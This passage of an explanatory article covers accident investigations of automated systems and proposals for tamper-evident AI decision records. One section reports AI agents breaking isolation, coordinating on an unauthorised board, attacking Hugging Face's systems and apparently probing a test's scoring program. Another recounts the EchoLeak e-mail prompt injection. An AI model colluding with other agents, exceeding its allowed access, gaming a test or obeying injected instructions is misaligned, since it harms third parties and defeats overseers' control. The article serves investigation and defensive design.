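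AECL found a second fault after another overdose in Yakima in January 1987. The program checked the turntable only when a one-byte variable was not zero. It added 1 to the variable on every pass instead of setting it to a fixed value such as 1. A byte can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

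Investigators had not managed to reproduce the Yakima failure. AECL spent a week checking the hardware, then found the fault by examining the software. It could then explain the failure step by step and correct the fault by giving a variable a fixed value.

The Therac-20 contained the same editing fault as the machine in Tyler, but its hardware stopped the beam, so the failure was harmless and could be studied. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew whenever new students began using the machine, sometimes three times a week. After hearing about Tyler, the university's physicist linked the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of editing.

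Leveson and Turner could not determine which software faults, if any, caused the first three Therac-25 overdoses. Nobody could calculate the exact doses either, because different machines delivered very different amounts under the same fault. Leveson adds in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete. When hospitals asked for a printed audit trail and the source code in 1987, AECL replied that the machine lacked the memory for an audit trail and refused to release the code.

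### The 737 MAX: a good recorder and a bad specification

Coding errors such as those in the Therac-25 are an unusual cause of accidents. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes fit that pattern. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

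Both aircraft had a hand-written function called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. If the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, and it could act again five seconds after the pilots countered it, so it kept pushing the nose down when that sensor gave a false high reading.

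The flight recorders survived both crashes. The Lion Air recorder showed that the two sensors disagreed by about 21 degrees and that the crew had repeatedly countered the movements of the tail. It also held data from the previous flight, on which the same problem had occurred. That crew had switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. Investigators could compare two flights with the same faulty reading and different outcomes without recreating either.

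In their final report of October 2019, the Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor. They showed that a wrong switch setting on the type of test equipment the shop used could cause such an error. They could not confirm that mechanics had tested the sensor properly after fitting it to the aircraft.

MCAS had done what Boeing designed it to do with the reading it received, so the most important software fault was in its specification. The NTSB found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to unwanted MCAS movements in a simulator, but without the false sensor reading that could cause them, so the pilots didn't face the other alarms that the same reading would set off. An exact replay of the program would have reproduced its output without exposing this mistake.

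Good recordings did not settle what caused the false sensor reading in the Ethiopian crash. The Ethiopian investigators attributed it to an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor. The recorder captured the signal that reached the computer, but not what had happened to the sensor.

### Uber in Tempe: changing labels and the code that handled them

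On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel, but Uber's automated system was driving. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the system's actions to within tenths of a second. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

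| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
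| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The classifier produced the changing labels, but a separate rule made them much more dangerous. Whenever the label changed, the program ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting where it would go. Suppose it had measured someone 10, 9 and then 8 metres to the left of the car's path. Together, the three positions show a person walking towards the path. If the label changed at the third measurement, the program would use only the 8-metre position, and it couldn't calculate a speed from a single position. Each new label would discard the earlier positions again, even if every measurement was right.

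Another rule delayed the braking. When Uber's system could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or by increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, it treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it checked the danger or waited for the operator to take over, but it gave the operator no alert. If braking within the limits still couldn't prevent the collision, the system sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking.

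Braking within the two limits, the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 miles per hour. It was about 50 metres away when the classifier first chose "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact. If the program had kept the woman's earlier positions and predicted her path correctly at that point, the car might have had just enough room to stop, provided that it began braking almost immediately.

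Uber gave the NTSB comprehensive data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor readings. The investigators found that Uber's figures for the car's motion matched those in Volvo's own control modules. But Uber had set Volvo's automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, so the modules held no record of what Volvo's system would have done.

Volvo therefore simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber ran a simulation with its September 2018 software, which identified her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. By then Uber had changed both how the system combined sensor data and how it predicted movement, so the simulation doesn't show which change made the difference. Replaying the original software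 with only the history rule changed would have tested that rule separately.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, not the software, as the probable cause. Video from inside the car showed that she had looked down at the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving and for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The agency listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. In its findings, it also criticised the design that ruled out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable.

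The timeline shows every relevant label but not why the classifier kept switching between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Investigators could still identify the written rules that caused the system to fail to predict the woman's path when the label changed. Uber could repair the history rule without first finding out why the classifier had switched labels.

### The Tesla crash: a record that went missing

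On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Denies Tesla Motion For Summary Judgement In Wrongful Death Suit* (2025), data from the car showed that McGee had used the accelerator to override Autopilot's set speed of 45 miles per hour and was driving at 62.

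The car had recorded the crash in detail. Electrek (2025), a website about electric vehicles that is sharply critical of Tesla's conduct, reports that within about three minutes the car had combined sensor video and other data into a single file and uploaded it to Tesla. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, explains that Tesla's computers confirmed receiving this "collision snapshot". The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did.

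For years, the police and the victims' lawyers could not obtain the file. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician there gave him a thumb drive with data from one of them and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later said that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that the computer had sent data during the visit.

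Tesla maintained that it couldn't find the snapshot on its own servers either. It could normally search for one in two indexes, one by the Autopilot computer's identity number and the other by the trip number (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). A member of the Autopilot team gave testimony suggesting that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the company's copy. Law360 reports that the team's manager thought somebody had deleted or moved it by accident but could not explain how or why.

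The victims' lawyers eventually recovered the car's copy of the snapshot because the Florida Highway Patrol had kept the computers. Marking a file for deletion doesn't immediately erase its contents, but the computer may later overwrite them. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The lawyers' technical expert, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected because this could have started a software update and destroyed the evidence. In October 2024, five and a half years after the crash, he examined a forensic copy of the computer's contents. Within minutes he found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

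He used the data to make an annotated video of what the car had detected. The car recognised a parked vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and it planned a path straight through the vehicle. At 62 miles per hour, it would have covered those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, lists the stop sign among the things Autopilot detected. The video doesn't show why the car planned a path through an object it had recognised.

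Tesla's lawyer argued that the video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the victims' lawyer argued that it showed the car failing to warn him that the road was ending. Both could be right, because an attentive driver might have stopped, and a better system might have warned a driver who wasn't paying attention.

The trial was mostly about how Tesla allowed people to use Autopilot. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, written from the defence's side, identifies the main design questions as whether drivers could activate Autopilot in unsafe conditions and whether it monitored their attention well enough. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes one disputed feature. Autopilot switched itself off if a driver ignored repeated warnings, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into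 drive. McGee had lost access 23 times in three months, including once on the journey that ended in the crash. An expert for the victims said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, but Tesla called that claim too speculative.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent liable and ordered it to pay $243 million. That percentage is Tesla's share of legal responsibility and doesn't measure how much each part of the software contributed. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered it to reimburse the victims' side for the cost of recovering the data. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that she also refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

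### Hundreds of agents in one incident

In the other cases, investigators had to reconstruct the behaviour of one machine at a time. In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had been testing its AI agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent here is a language model that can use software tools and take many steps by itself.

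METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Investigators could study how the agents had worked together from the surviving messages, which they could not have done from a log of each agent's final action.

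Records can prevent harm only if someone examines them while the system is running. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents in time to stop it. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had likely been responsible.

METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. This caution is justified because the messages show only what the agents told each other, and a model's text can omit what influenced it, as the experiments on stated reasoning found. Rerunning one agent from its saved input could test whether a particular message changed its behaviour. To repeat the whole incident exactly, investigators would need every agent's input and random choices, the order of the messages, and the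 outside computers' original responses.

Part of the fault lay outside the models. The isolation between the agents had failed, whatever led them to attack, and engineers can investigate that failure like any other security fault. It is much harder to establish why so many agents joined in, because that depends on learned behaviour.

### Are hand-written systems easier to investigate?

| Case | What was recorded | What could be reproduced | Where the fault lay | What stayed unknown |
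|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Very little | The editing fault in Tyler, but not the 1987 failure in Yakima | Written code, and a design that relied on it for safety | Cause of the first three overdoses; exact doses |
| 737 MAX | Flight data and cockpit sound | A calibration error like Lion Air's | Specification of MCAS, and false sensor readings | Why the Ethiopian sensor failed |
| Uber | Labels, predicted paths, motion and video | The sensor record in playback; the encounter in simulations | Operator, safety management and written rules, with a classifier that kept changing its labels | Why the labels changed |
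| Tesla | Sensor video, detections and planned path | A video of what the car detected | Disputed; the jury held both driver and Tesla responsible | How Tesla's copy disappeared; why the car planned that path |
| Hugging Face | Over 70,000 messages and files | Exact replay would need the complete state of every agent | Failed isolation and the agents' behaviour | What motivated the agents |

Hand-written logic did not make the Therac-25 accidents easy to investigate. AECL had the complete source code from the beginning, yet it blamed a switch for one overdose and told two hospitals that overdoses were impossible. With a timestamped log of the operator's keystrokes, investigators of the first accident in Tyler might have found the quick correction before the second patient was treated. The 737 MAX's software was equally conventional, but the plane had a flight recorder designed to survive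 a crash, which accounts for most of the large difference between the two investigations.

Access to the record can matter just as much. Uber and Tesla each had detailed data from its own crash, involving a car that used learned perception. Uber gave its data to a public agency that doesn't assign blame or legal liability, and the data could be partly checked against Volvo's modules. Tesla held the main copy of its data while facing a lawsuit over the crash. The victims' side needed a court case, a preserved computer and an outside expert to see what the car had recorded. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened its controls and he would not be able to extract the data from a similar crash today.

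Hand-written systems can have these problems too. The physicist in Tyler said that AECL had told him it knew of no other overexposures, although it had already investigated the Hamilton accident. Hospitals didn't know about each other's cases, so they couldn't compare them. The company controlled both the source code and the reports of earlier failures, so outsiders had neither a good record of one accident nor a list of similar ones.

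These five cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can illustrate these effects but not measure them. The accidents happened decades apart, in industries with different rules and investigators. Computer memory was scarce when AECL refused to add an audit trail, and a modern radiation machine with hand-written software could store far more data. To measure the effect of the technology alone, researchers would need many accidents in which hand-written and learned systems had similar recorders and investigators had similar access.

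The cases suggest that investigators can sometimes find a fault in written code by reading it, even when they can't reproduce the failure. AECL found the one-byte counter this way, because someone could follow the program and see that 255 plus 1 became zero. Investigators can't read a network's weights like this, so without a complete record to rerun, they have much less to work with than AECL did.

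In Tempe this disadvantage was limited because the classifier passed its labels to hand-written code, and the system recorded both the labels and the predictions based on them. If a single network had turned sensor data directly into steering and braking commands, there might have been no labels or history rule for investigators to find.

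## What the record of a decision must contain

Investigators can only use what a system stored, so its designers have to decide in advance what someone will need after an accident. They can work this out from four questions:

- What happened?
- Can an investigator replay the decision?
- Why did the system choose this output rather than another?
- Was it right to act on that output, given the information available at the time?

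A record can allow an exact replay without containing enough information to judge whether the decision was right. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment system in which a learned model scores each transaction for fraud and a written rule holds those scoring 0.75 or higher for review. One transaction scores 0.72, passes, and turns out to be fraudulent. Anyone with the model and the input can reproduce the score, but to judge whether the system should have let the payment through, an investigator also needs the threshold and the reasons for it. The score may have been wrong, or the threshold may have been too high for that type of transaction.

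### From the questions to the fields

| Question | What to store |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Time and identity of the decision; output; warnings; what people saw and did, and when; outcome |
| Can an investigator replay it? | Exact input, with prompts, retrieved text and earlier state; hashes of weights, code and configuration; hardware, numerical settings and random seeds |
| Why this output? | Scores; rejected alternatives; the threshold or rule that turned the scores into an action |
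| Was it right to act on it? | Whether conditions were inside the operating domain; links to training data, tests, known limits and changes |

The record must contain the exact input the model received. For a camera system, that means the image after other software has cropped and resized it. For a language model, it means the whole prompt, including the date that some software adds automatically and any text the system looked up. If a medical chatbot reads a dose from a web page, the operator has to store that text, because the page may change before anyone investigates.

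A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash, so a 32-byte hash is enough to identify a set of weights. The operator also has to keep the file, because the weights can't be rebuilt from the hash.

Timestamps from different clocks can be misleading. Suppose an aircraft logs an advisory at 14:32:07.5 and the pilot's control station logs a response at 14:32:07.3. Either the pilot acted before the advisory or the clocks were out of sync. An investigator needs a record of the difference between the clocks to tell which.

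The record also has to include what people saw. An investigator couldn't tell from the answer Waymo's remote assistant gave about the school bus whether the assistant had overlooked the signals or had received a picture that didn't show them. An empty entry is also ambiguous, because a supervisor who checks a decision and agrees with it may leave the same trace as one who was looking at a phone.

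The scores are useful only if the record also includes the rule for reading them, because the chosen action has the highest score in some ACAS Xu networks and the lowest in others. If a language model writes out its reasoning, the operator should store that reasoning as part of the output, not as the cause of the decision, because it may omit what changed the answer.

The record should include conditions outside the model, because whether it was right to act on the model's output often depends on them. For example, the requirements for the runway-sign classifier did not cover use at night. If its record showed that it had read a sign at midnight, an investigator would know that it had been used outside the conditions its developers had planned for, even if its confidence score was high.

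### One advisory, recorded twice

The table below gives a record for a single ACAS Xu advisory, once for the lookup table and once for a neural network. All the values are illustrative.

| Field | Lookup table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Time and identity | 14:32:07.0 UTC, aircraft 12, encounter 118, advisory 6 | Same |
| Input | Vertical separation already lost (τ = 0); intruder 8,510 feet away, 40° to the left, crossing to the right; both aircraft at 600 feet per second; previous advisory weak left | Same |
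| Version | Table for "weak left", version 4.1, hash 9c1e… | Network for τ = 0 and "weak left", version 2.3, hash 51d0… |
| Calculation | Nearest grid point: 8,000 feet, 38° to the left | 32-bit numbers, one state at a time, processor and software versions |
| Score: clear of conflict | 1.92 | 1.88 |
| Score: weak left | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Score: weak right | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| Score: strong left | 0.38 | 0.47 |
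| Score: strong right | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Rule and output | Lowest score wins: strong left | Same |
| Status | Sensors valid, one intruder, within range | Same |
| Human | Remote pilot's display showed the advisory at 14:32:07.2; pilot did not intervene | Same |
| Outcome, added later | Closest approach 1,900 feet at 14:32:17 | Same |
| Links | Costs and probabilities behind the table; test report | Table used for training; training settings; test report; known mismatches with the table |

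For the lookup table, the input and the version are enough to explain the lookup. An investigator can find the same entry in version 4.1 and see that "strong left" has the lowest cost.

The link to the costs and probabilities lets the investigator go further. Suppose a strong left turn costs 0.05 in itself. Nine times in ten it leads to a safe state with a cost of 0.2, and otherwise to a dangerous one with a cost of 1.5. Its total cost is

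0.05 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.38

A weak left turn costs only 0.02 in itself but leads to the dangerous state three times in ten:

0.02 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.61

The system chose the strong turn because it calculated that this would cut the chance of the dangerous state from 30 to 10 per cent. If those probabilities were unrealistic, the investigator has found the fault.

For the network, the same two fields let the investigator reproduce only the output. Rerunning version 2.3 on the input gives the same five scores, but none of the network's weights represents a 10 or 30 per cent chance of danger. The investigator can check the table the network learned from and find that strong left was the best choice there too. This suggests that the advisory was sound, but it doesn't show that the network produced it on the same basis.

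The scores show that the network's choice was close. Strong left beat weak left by 0.03, compared with 0.23 in the table, so a slightly different input might have changed the advisory. The investigator can test this by slightly changing the intruder's position in the input and running the network again.

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) makes the same distinction in its proposal for a standard format for decision records. For a rule-based system, the record can hold the whole path to the decision. For a neural network, it can hold the input, the output, the model's confidence and the authority the model had to act.

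### How much space a record takes

An ACAS Xu record can be very small. A compact version needs 8 bytes for the time, 8 for identity, 28 for the seven input values, 20 for the five scores, 4 for the advisory and status, and 32 for a hash that identifies the software and settings. These add up to 100 bytes. At one advisory per second, a full day takes

100 × 86,400 = 8.64 million bytes

or about 9 megabytes. The real system has to deal with uncertain sensors and sometimes with many intruders. If it considered ten plausible states for each of 30 intruders, it would have to store 300 sets of inputs and scores every second, which would take about 1.25 gigabytes a day. The tables or networks take up space too, but the operator stores them only once per version.

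Cameras produce far more data. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, takes 6.2 megabytes. A car with eight such cameras, each taking 30 images a second, would produce

6.2 × 8 × 30 ≈ 1,500 megabytes per second

or about 5.4 terabytes an hour. Ordinary video compression might reduce this a hundredfold, to 54 gigabytes, but it does so by discarding detail. A network can respond to differences too faint for a person to see, so a replay from the compressed video might give a different answer. Designers could avoid this by compressing each image first and giving the network the decompressed version. The stored file would then contain exactly what the network received, although the extra step takes time and might make the network less accurate.

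A record can also store what the network detected instead of the images. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes such records for robots that make ten decisions a second. Each record lists the detected objects, the sensors that supported each detection, the chosen action, the alternatives and what would have changed the choice. At 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision, one robot produces roughly 2 to 4 gigabytes a day. Temel calculates that 100,000 robots would need more than 30 petabytes for six months of records. That figure assumes 2 kilobytes per decision, and at 5 kilobytes they would need about 78 petabytes. Temel expects compression to reduce the 30 petabytes to between 2 and 5, but hasn't tested this at scale.

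An investigator can use such a record to explain why a robot stopped for a worker it had detected. If the robot failed to detect the worker, the record has no entry for that person, and without the images the investigator can't tell whether the camera's view was blocked or the network made a mistake.

Many systems therefore keep full sensor data only around unusual events. Uncompressed footage from the eight cameras for the 30 seconds before and after an event would take up about 90 gigabytes. But the system has to recognise the event to save the data. It can easily detect a crash, but it may not detect that the car has wrongly driven past a stopped school bus.

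Plans to store more detail about risky decisions than routine ones have the same weakness, and are most likely to miss confident mistakes. Solozobov's format has three levels, with estimated sizes of 200 to 500 bytes, 2 to 5 kilobytes and 5 to 20 kilobytes. An operator might use the smallest for routine decisions and a larger one when risk is high or confidence is low. The transaction that scored 0.72 could then count as routine, and its record would not have to include the score or the threshold.

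Random sampling avoids this bias and is good for estimating how often a system makes a type of error. But an operator who keeps one decision in a hundred has only a 1 per cent chance of having the record of a particular decision that killed someone. Solozobov estimates that full records become infeasible above about 100,000 decisions per second, so there is little reason to sample for a system that decides once per second.

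Privacy rules can also limit what a record contains. Operators sometimes store a hash of personal data instead of the data itself. An investigator who later obtains the original data can use the hash to confirm that it matches, but nobody can replay a decision from the hash alone. A hash may not protect privacy either. If the hidden value is a person's age, anyone with the hash can hash every age from 0 to 120 and see which one matches, unless the operator mixed in a secret value. Solozobov recommends encryption for inputs that authorised investigators may have to read.

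### Published proposals

Proposals for decision records differ mainly in which of the four questions they address. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for organisations that may have good reasons to keep their rules or data secret. Before making any decisions, the organisation publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the rule without revealing it. After each decision, it supplies a mathematical proof that the fixed rule produced the output. People can then check that the organisation applied the same rule to everyone. For an ACAS Xu network, such a proof could show that version 2.3 gave the advisory, but not why it did so or whether the turn was safe.

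Winfield and Jirotka's *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) is closer to accident investigation. It proposes that every robot carry the equivalent of a flight recorder to continuously store sensor data and the robot's internal state. These records would help most in establishing what happened, as the recorded labels and predicted paths did in Tempe.

Solozobov's decision format covers more of the surrounding system. It has fields for the input, the logic, the quality of the data, any human intervention, the time, and the other systems that fed into the decision or relied on it. In Uber's test car, a record of the connections between systems could have shown on every trip that Volvo's automatic braking was off.

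The format requires only ten fields in every record. These don't include the input or the model version, so a valid record may not be enough to replay the decision. Even the full version has no separate fields for hardware or random seeds, although developers can add their own. It records who overrode a decision, when and why, but not what was on that person's screen.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) concentrates on the system's history. The proposed trail records which data developers used, which tests they ran, who approved each release and when anyone changed a prompt or setting. In one hypothetical case, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank could use the trail to look up which version made the recommendation, what instructions it had and who had approved it, instead of piecing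 this together from e-mails.

If a decision record names a deployment, a reader can use a trail like this to find the related tests and approvals. The trail alone may not contain the decision. By default, Ojewale and colleagues' software can store hashes of a chatbot's requests and responses instead of the text, so the bank would also need a fuller log to replay the conversation. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but not which one caused another.

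None of the evidence for these proposals comes from a real accident.

| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Kroll and colleagues | Legal and technical argument with examples |
| Winfield and Jirotka | Argument and outline of a recorder |
| Solozobov | Comparison with over 25 other formats; speeds estimated from tests of other systems |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Small working software library; invented cases |
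| Temel | 500 simulated decisions by a warehouse robot |

Of these tests, only Temel's measured how complete the records were, and its results need caution. Temel chose how often the simulated sensors and logs would fail, and estimated the scores of rival methods instead of running them. Temel reports that 98.1 per cent of decisions could be reconstructed, but also that 23 of the 500 could not, which would make the figure 95.4 per cent. A decision counted as reconstructable if the log contained an action, alternatives and a reason. The test didn't check whether an independent investigator could use the log to find a fault.

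### Agents that act in many steps

An AI agent can take dozens of steps before making what a person would call a decision. Suppose a hospital agent looks up a patient's weight, calculates a dose and orders the drug. If the dose is wrong, a record of the final order won't show whether the agent looked up the wrong patient, misread the weight or miscalculated the dose.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts and passes its requests to tools. For each tool, it recommends recording the version, the request, the response, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. Reading the database again during an investigation could give a different answer, because the patient's weight may have changed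 since the order.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An e-mail with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had failed to identify the instructions as malicious or had identified them and followed them anyway. To find out more, they write, investigators would need the e-mail, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's written reasoning and details of the changes Microsoft made afterwards.

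Logs can contain sensitive inputs and so become a target for attackers, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) point out in a companion report to their research priorities for AI safety. They describe keeping a detailed, protected log for the operator and a simpler list of actions for the user. Operators may also delete logs too early. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, which would be too short if a harm came to light after three months.

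### Which step determined the result?

Even a complete log doesn't show which step affected the outcome. An investigator can rerun a step several times and see how the final result changes, but the measured effect depends on what happens to the later steps. Mahale (2026) demonstrates this in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* with a simulated chain of four steps. Step 2 is a retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 4 is an action that copies this value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the two values. Steps 1 and 3 don't affect the outcome.

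Suppose the retrieval returned 1 and step 4 copied it, so the outcome was 1. If the investigator reruns the useless step 1 and lets all later steps make new random choices, the retrieval returns 0 half the time. The average outcome falls to 0.5, so step 1 appears to have an effect of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Rerunning the retrieval itself gives the same figure.

The problem disappears if the later steps reuse their original random numbers. Rerunning step 1 then changes nothing, so its effect is 0, while the retrieval's effect is still −0.5. But an effect of 0 doesn't prove that a step had no influence. In about one run in ten, the original random number makes step 4 reverse the retrieval. The outcome is then (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 if the retrieval is 1 and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 if it is 0, so the retrieval seems to have no effect, although it determines what step 4 does.

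Investigators also have to define "the step that determined the result." Mahale compared two rules on 60 runs of the chain. One selects the last step that could still change the outcome, which was step 4 in every run. The other selects the step with the largest effect when later steps reuse their random numbers, which was the retrieval in 52 runs. In the hospital example, the first rule might select the order and the second the search that found the wrong patient. Both results can be useful, because a check before the order could have stopped the error and a better search could have prevented it.

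To make such tests possible, Mahale proposes that each step's record include its number, its type and the step whose output it used. A step's random numbers should depend only on the run, the step number and, if an investigator reruns the step, which repeat it is. Suppose an agent instead draws them from one shared list that begins 0.3, 0.8, 0.1, and steps 1, 2 and 3 use one each. If a changed version of step 2 needs two numbers, step 3 will get the next number in the list instead of 0.1. Step 3 might then behave differently for a reason unrelated to step 2's output. Mahale says this requirement takes no extra work at design time but is impossible to add afterwards.

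Each tool also needs a label that shows whether it is safe to run again. An investigator can safely repeat a calculation, but repeating a drug order could send the patient a second dose.

The requirement that takes the most storage is to record the probability of every option at each random choice. For a language model with 100,000 possible tokens, at two bytes per probability, this would take 200 kilobytes per generated token, or 200 megabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens. Storing only the 20 most probable tokens at each choice, at eight bytes each, would take 160 kilobytes for the whole text. This would reveal most near-ties but make some of the comparisons less precise.

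Mahale tested the methods only on small simulated systems. Mahale also planned an experiment to compare the steps that look important in ordinary logs with the steps that changed the result, but had no live system to run it on.

When several companies run parts of the same agent, the record of each run may be split among them. A hospital might hold the patient database, an AI company the model's prompts, and a pharmacy the order. Mahale recommends that they all store a common identifier for each run and document who holds which part of the record. Without the identifier, an investigator might have three complete logs and still be unable to tell which database search led to which order.

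## How to show that a record is complete and unaltered

Even a record with all the right fields is useful only if investigators can trust it. Suppose a hospital's AI system orders a fatal dose of a drug. Someone at the hospital could later change the dose in the record or delete the entry. The system might never have written an entry, or the entry might name the model the hospital had approved when a cheaper one calculated the dose. Cryptography can expose most changes and deletions, but entries that were never written and false model names are harder to detect.

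### Chaining the entries together

Engineers often protect a log with a hash chain, in which the program hashes each entry together with the hash of the entry before:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

A toy hash function shows how this works. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new record and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 1, and the records are an intruder's distance in feet at three successive advisories.

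| Entry | Distance | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,510 | 7 × 1 + 8,510 = 8,517 | 517 |
| 2 | 7,900 | 7 × 517 + 7,900 = 11,519 | 519 |
| 3 | 7,300 | 7 × 519 + 7,300 = 10,933 | 933 |

Suppose someone changes the second distance to 8,300 feet to make a late turn look reasonable. Recalculating the hash gives 7 × 517 + 8,300 = 11,919, so the stored hash should be 919, but the log contains 519. If the forger also changes the stored hash to 919, the third entry's hash is then wrong, because 7 × 919 + 7,300 = 13,733 gives 733 and the log contains 933.

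It is easy to alter the record without changing the toy function's result, since a distance of 6,900 feet also gives 519. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

The end of the chain is a weak point, because no later entry depends on it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions at ten positions. The chain alone exposed changes and deletions at every position except the last entry. If someone removes the last hundred entries, the rest still form a valid chain. Replaying the chain alone therefore can't reveal the removal, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying it can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail.

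### Signatures and outside witnesses

The simulated forger must not have recalculated the later hashes, because the chain alone would not have revealed the forgery if they had. An operator who controls the log can recalculate them. In the example, replacing the last two hashes with 919 and 733 makes the altered log consistent.

Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it. If the recorder signs every hash, an employee without the key can't rebuild the chain of hashes unnoticed. Some systems also calculate a new key at regular intervals. *EmLog* (2017) describes one such scheme, in which someone who steals the current key can't use it to forge entries from earlier intervals. Neither method stops an operator who has kept all the keys from rewriting the record.

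An auditor can rule out changes to the log only if someone other than the operator has a record of its earlier state. The operator could, for example, send the latest hash to a regulator every hour. If the regulator received 933 and the log up to that point now gives 733, the log has changed. The operator should also send the latest sequence number, because someone who deletes entries and rebuilds the chain can renumber the rest. If the regulator received number 43,200 at noon and the log has only 43,150 entries up to then, 50 are missing.

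A witness also prevents the operator from keeping two valid chains and showing one to the regulator and the other to a court. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, publishing the hashes outside the system was the only method that exposed this.

The operator can still rewrite anything it has recorded since it last sent a hash. In *Accountability of Things* (2023), each device therefore sends the hash of every entry to an outside notary, which publishes a single combined hash for each period, such as an hour. The notary calculates this combined hash using a structure similar to a Merkle tree. For eight entries, a Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs to give four, then two, then one, called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the tree, the notary needs to supply only the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8.

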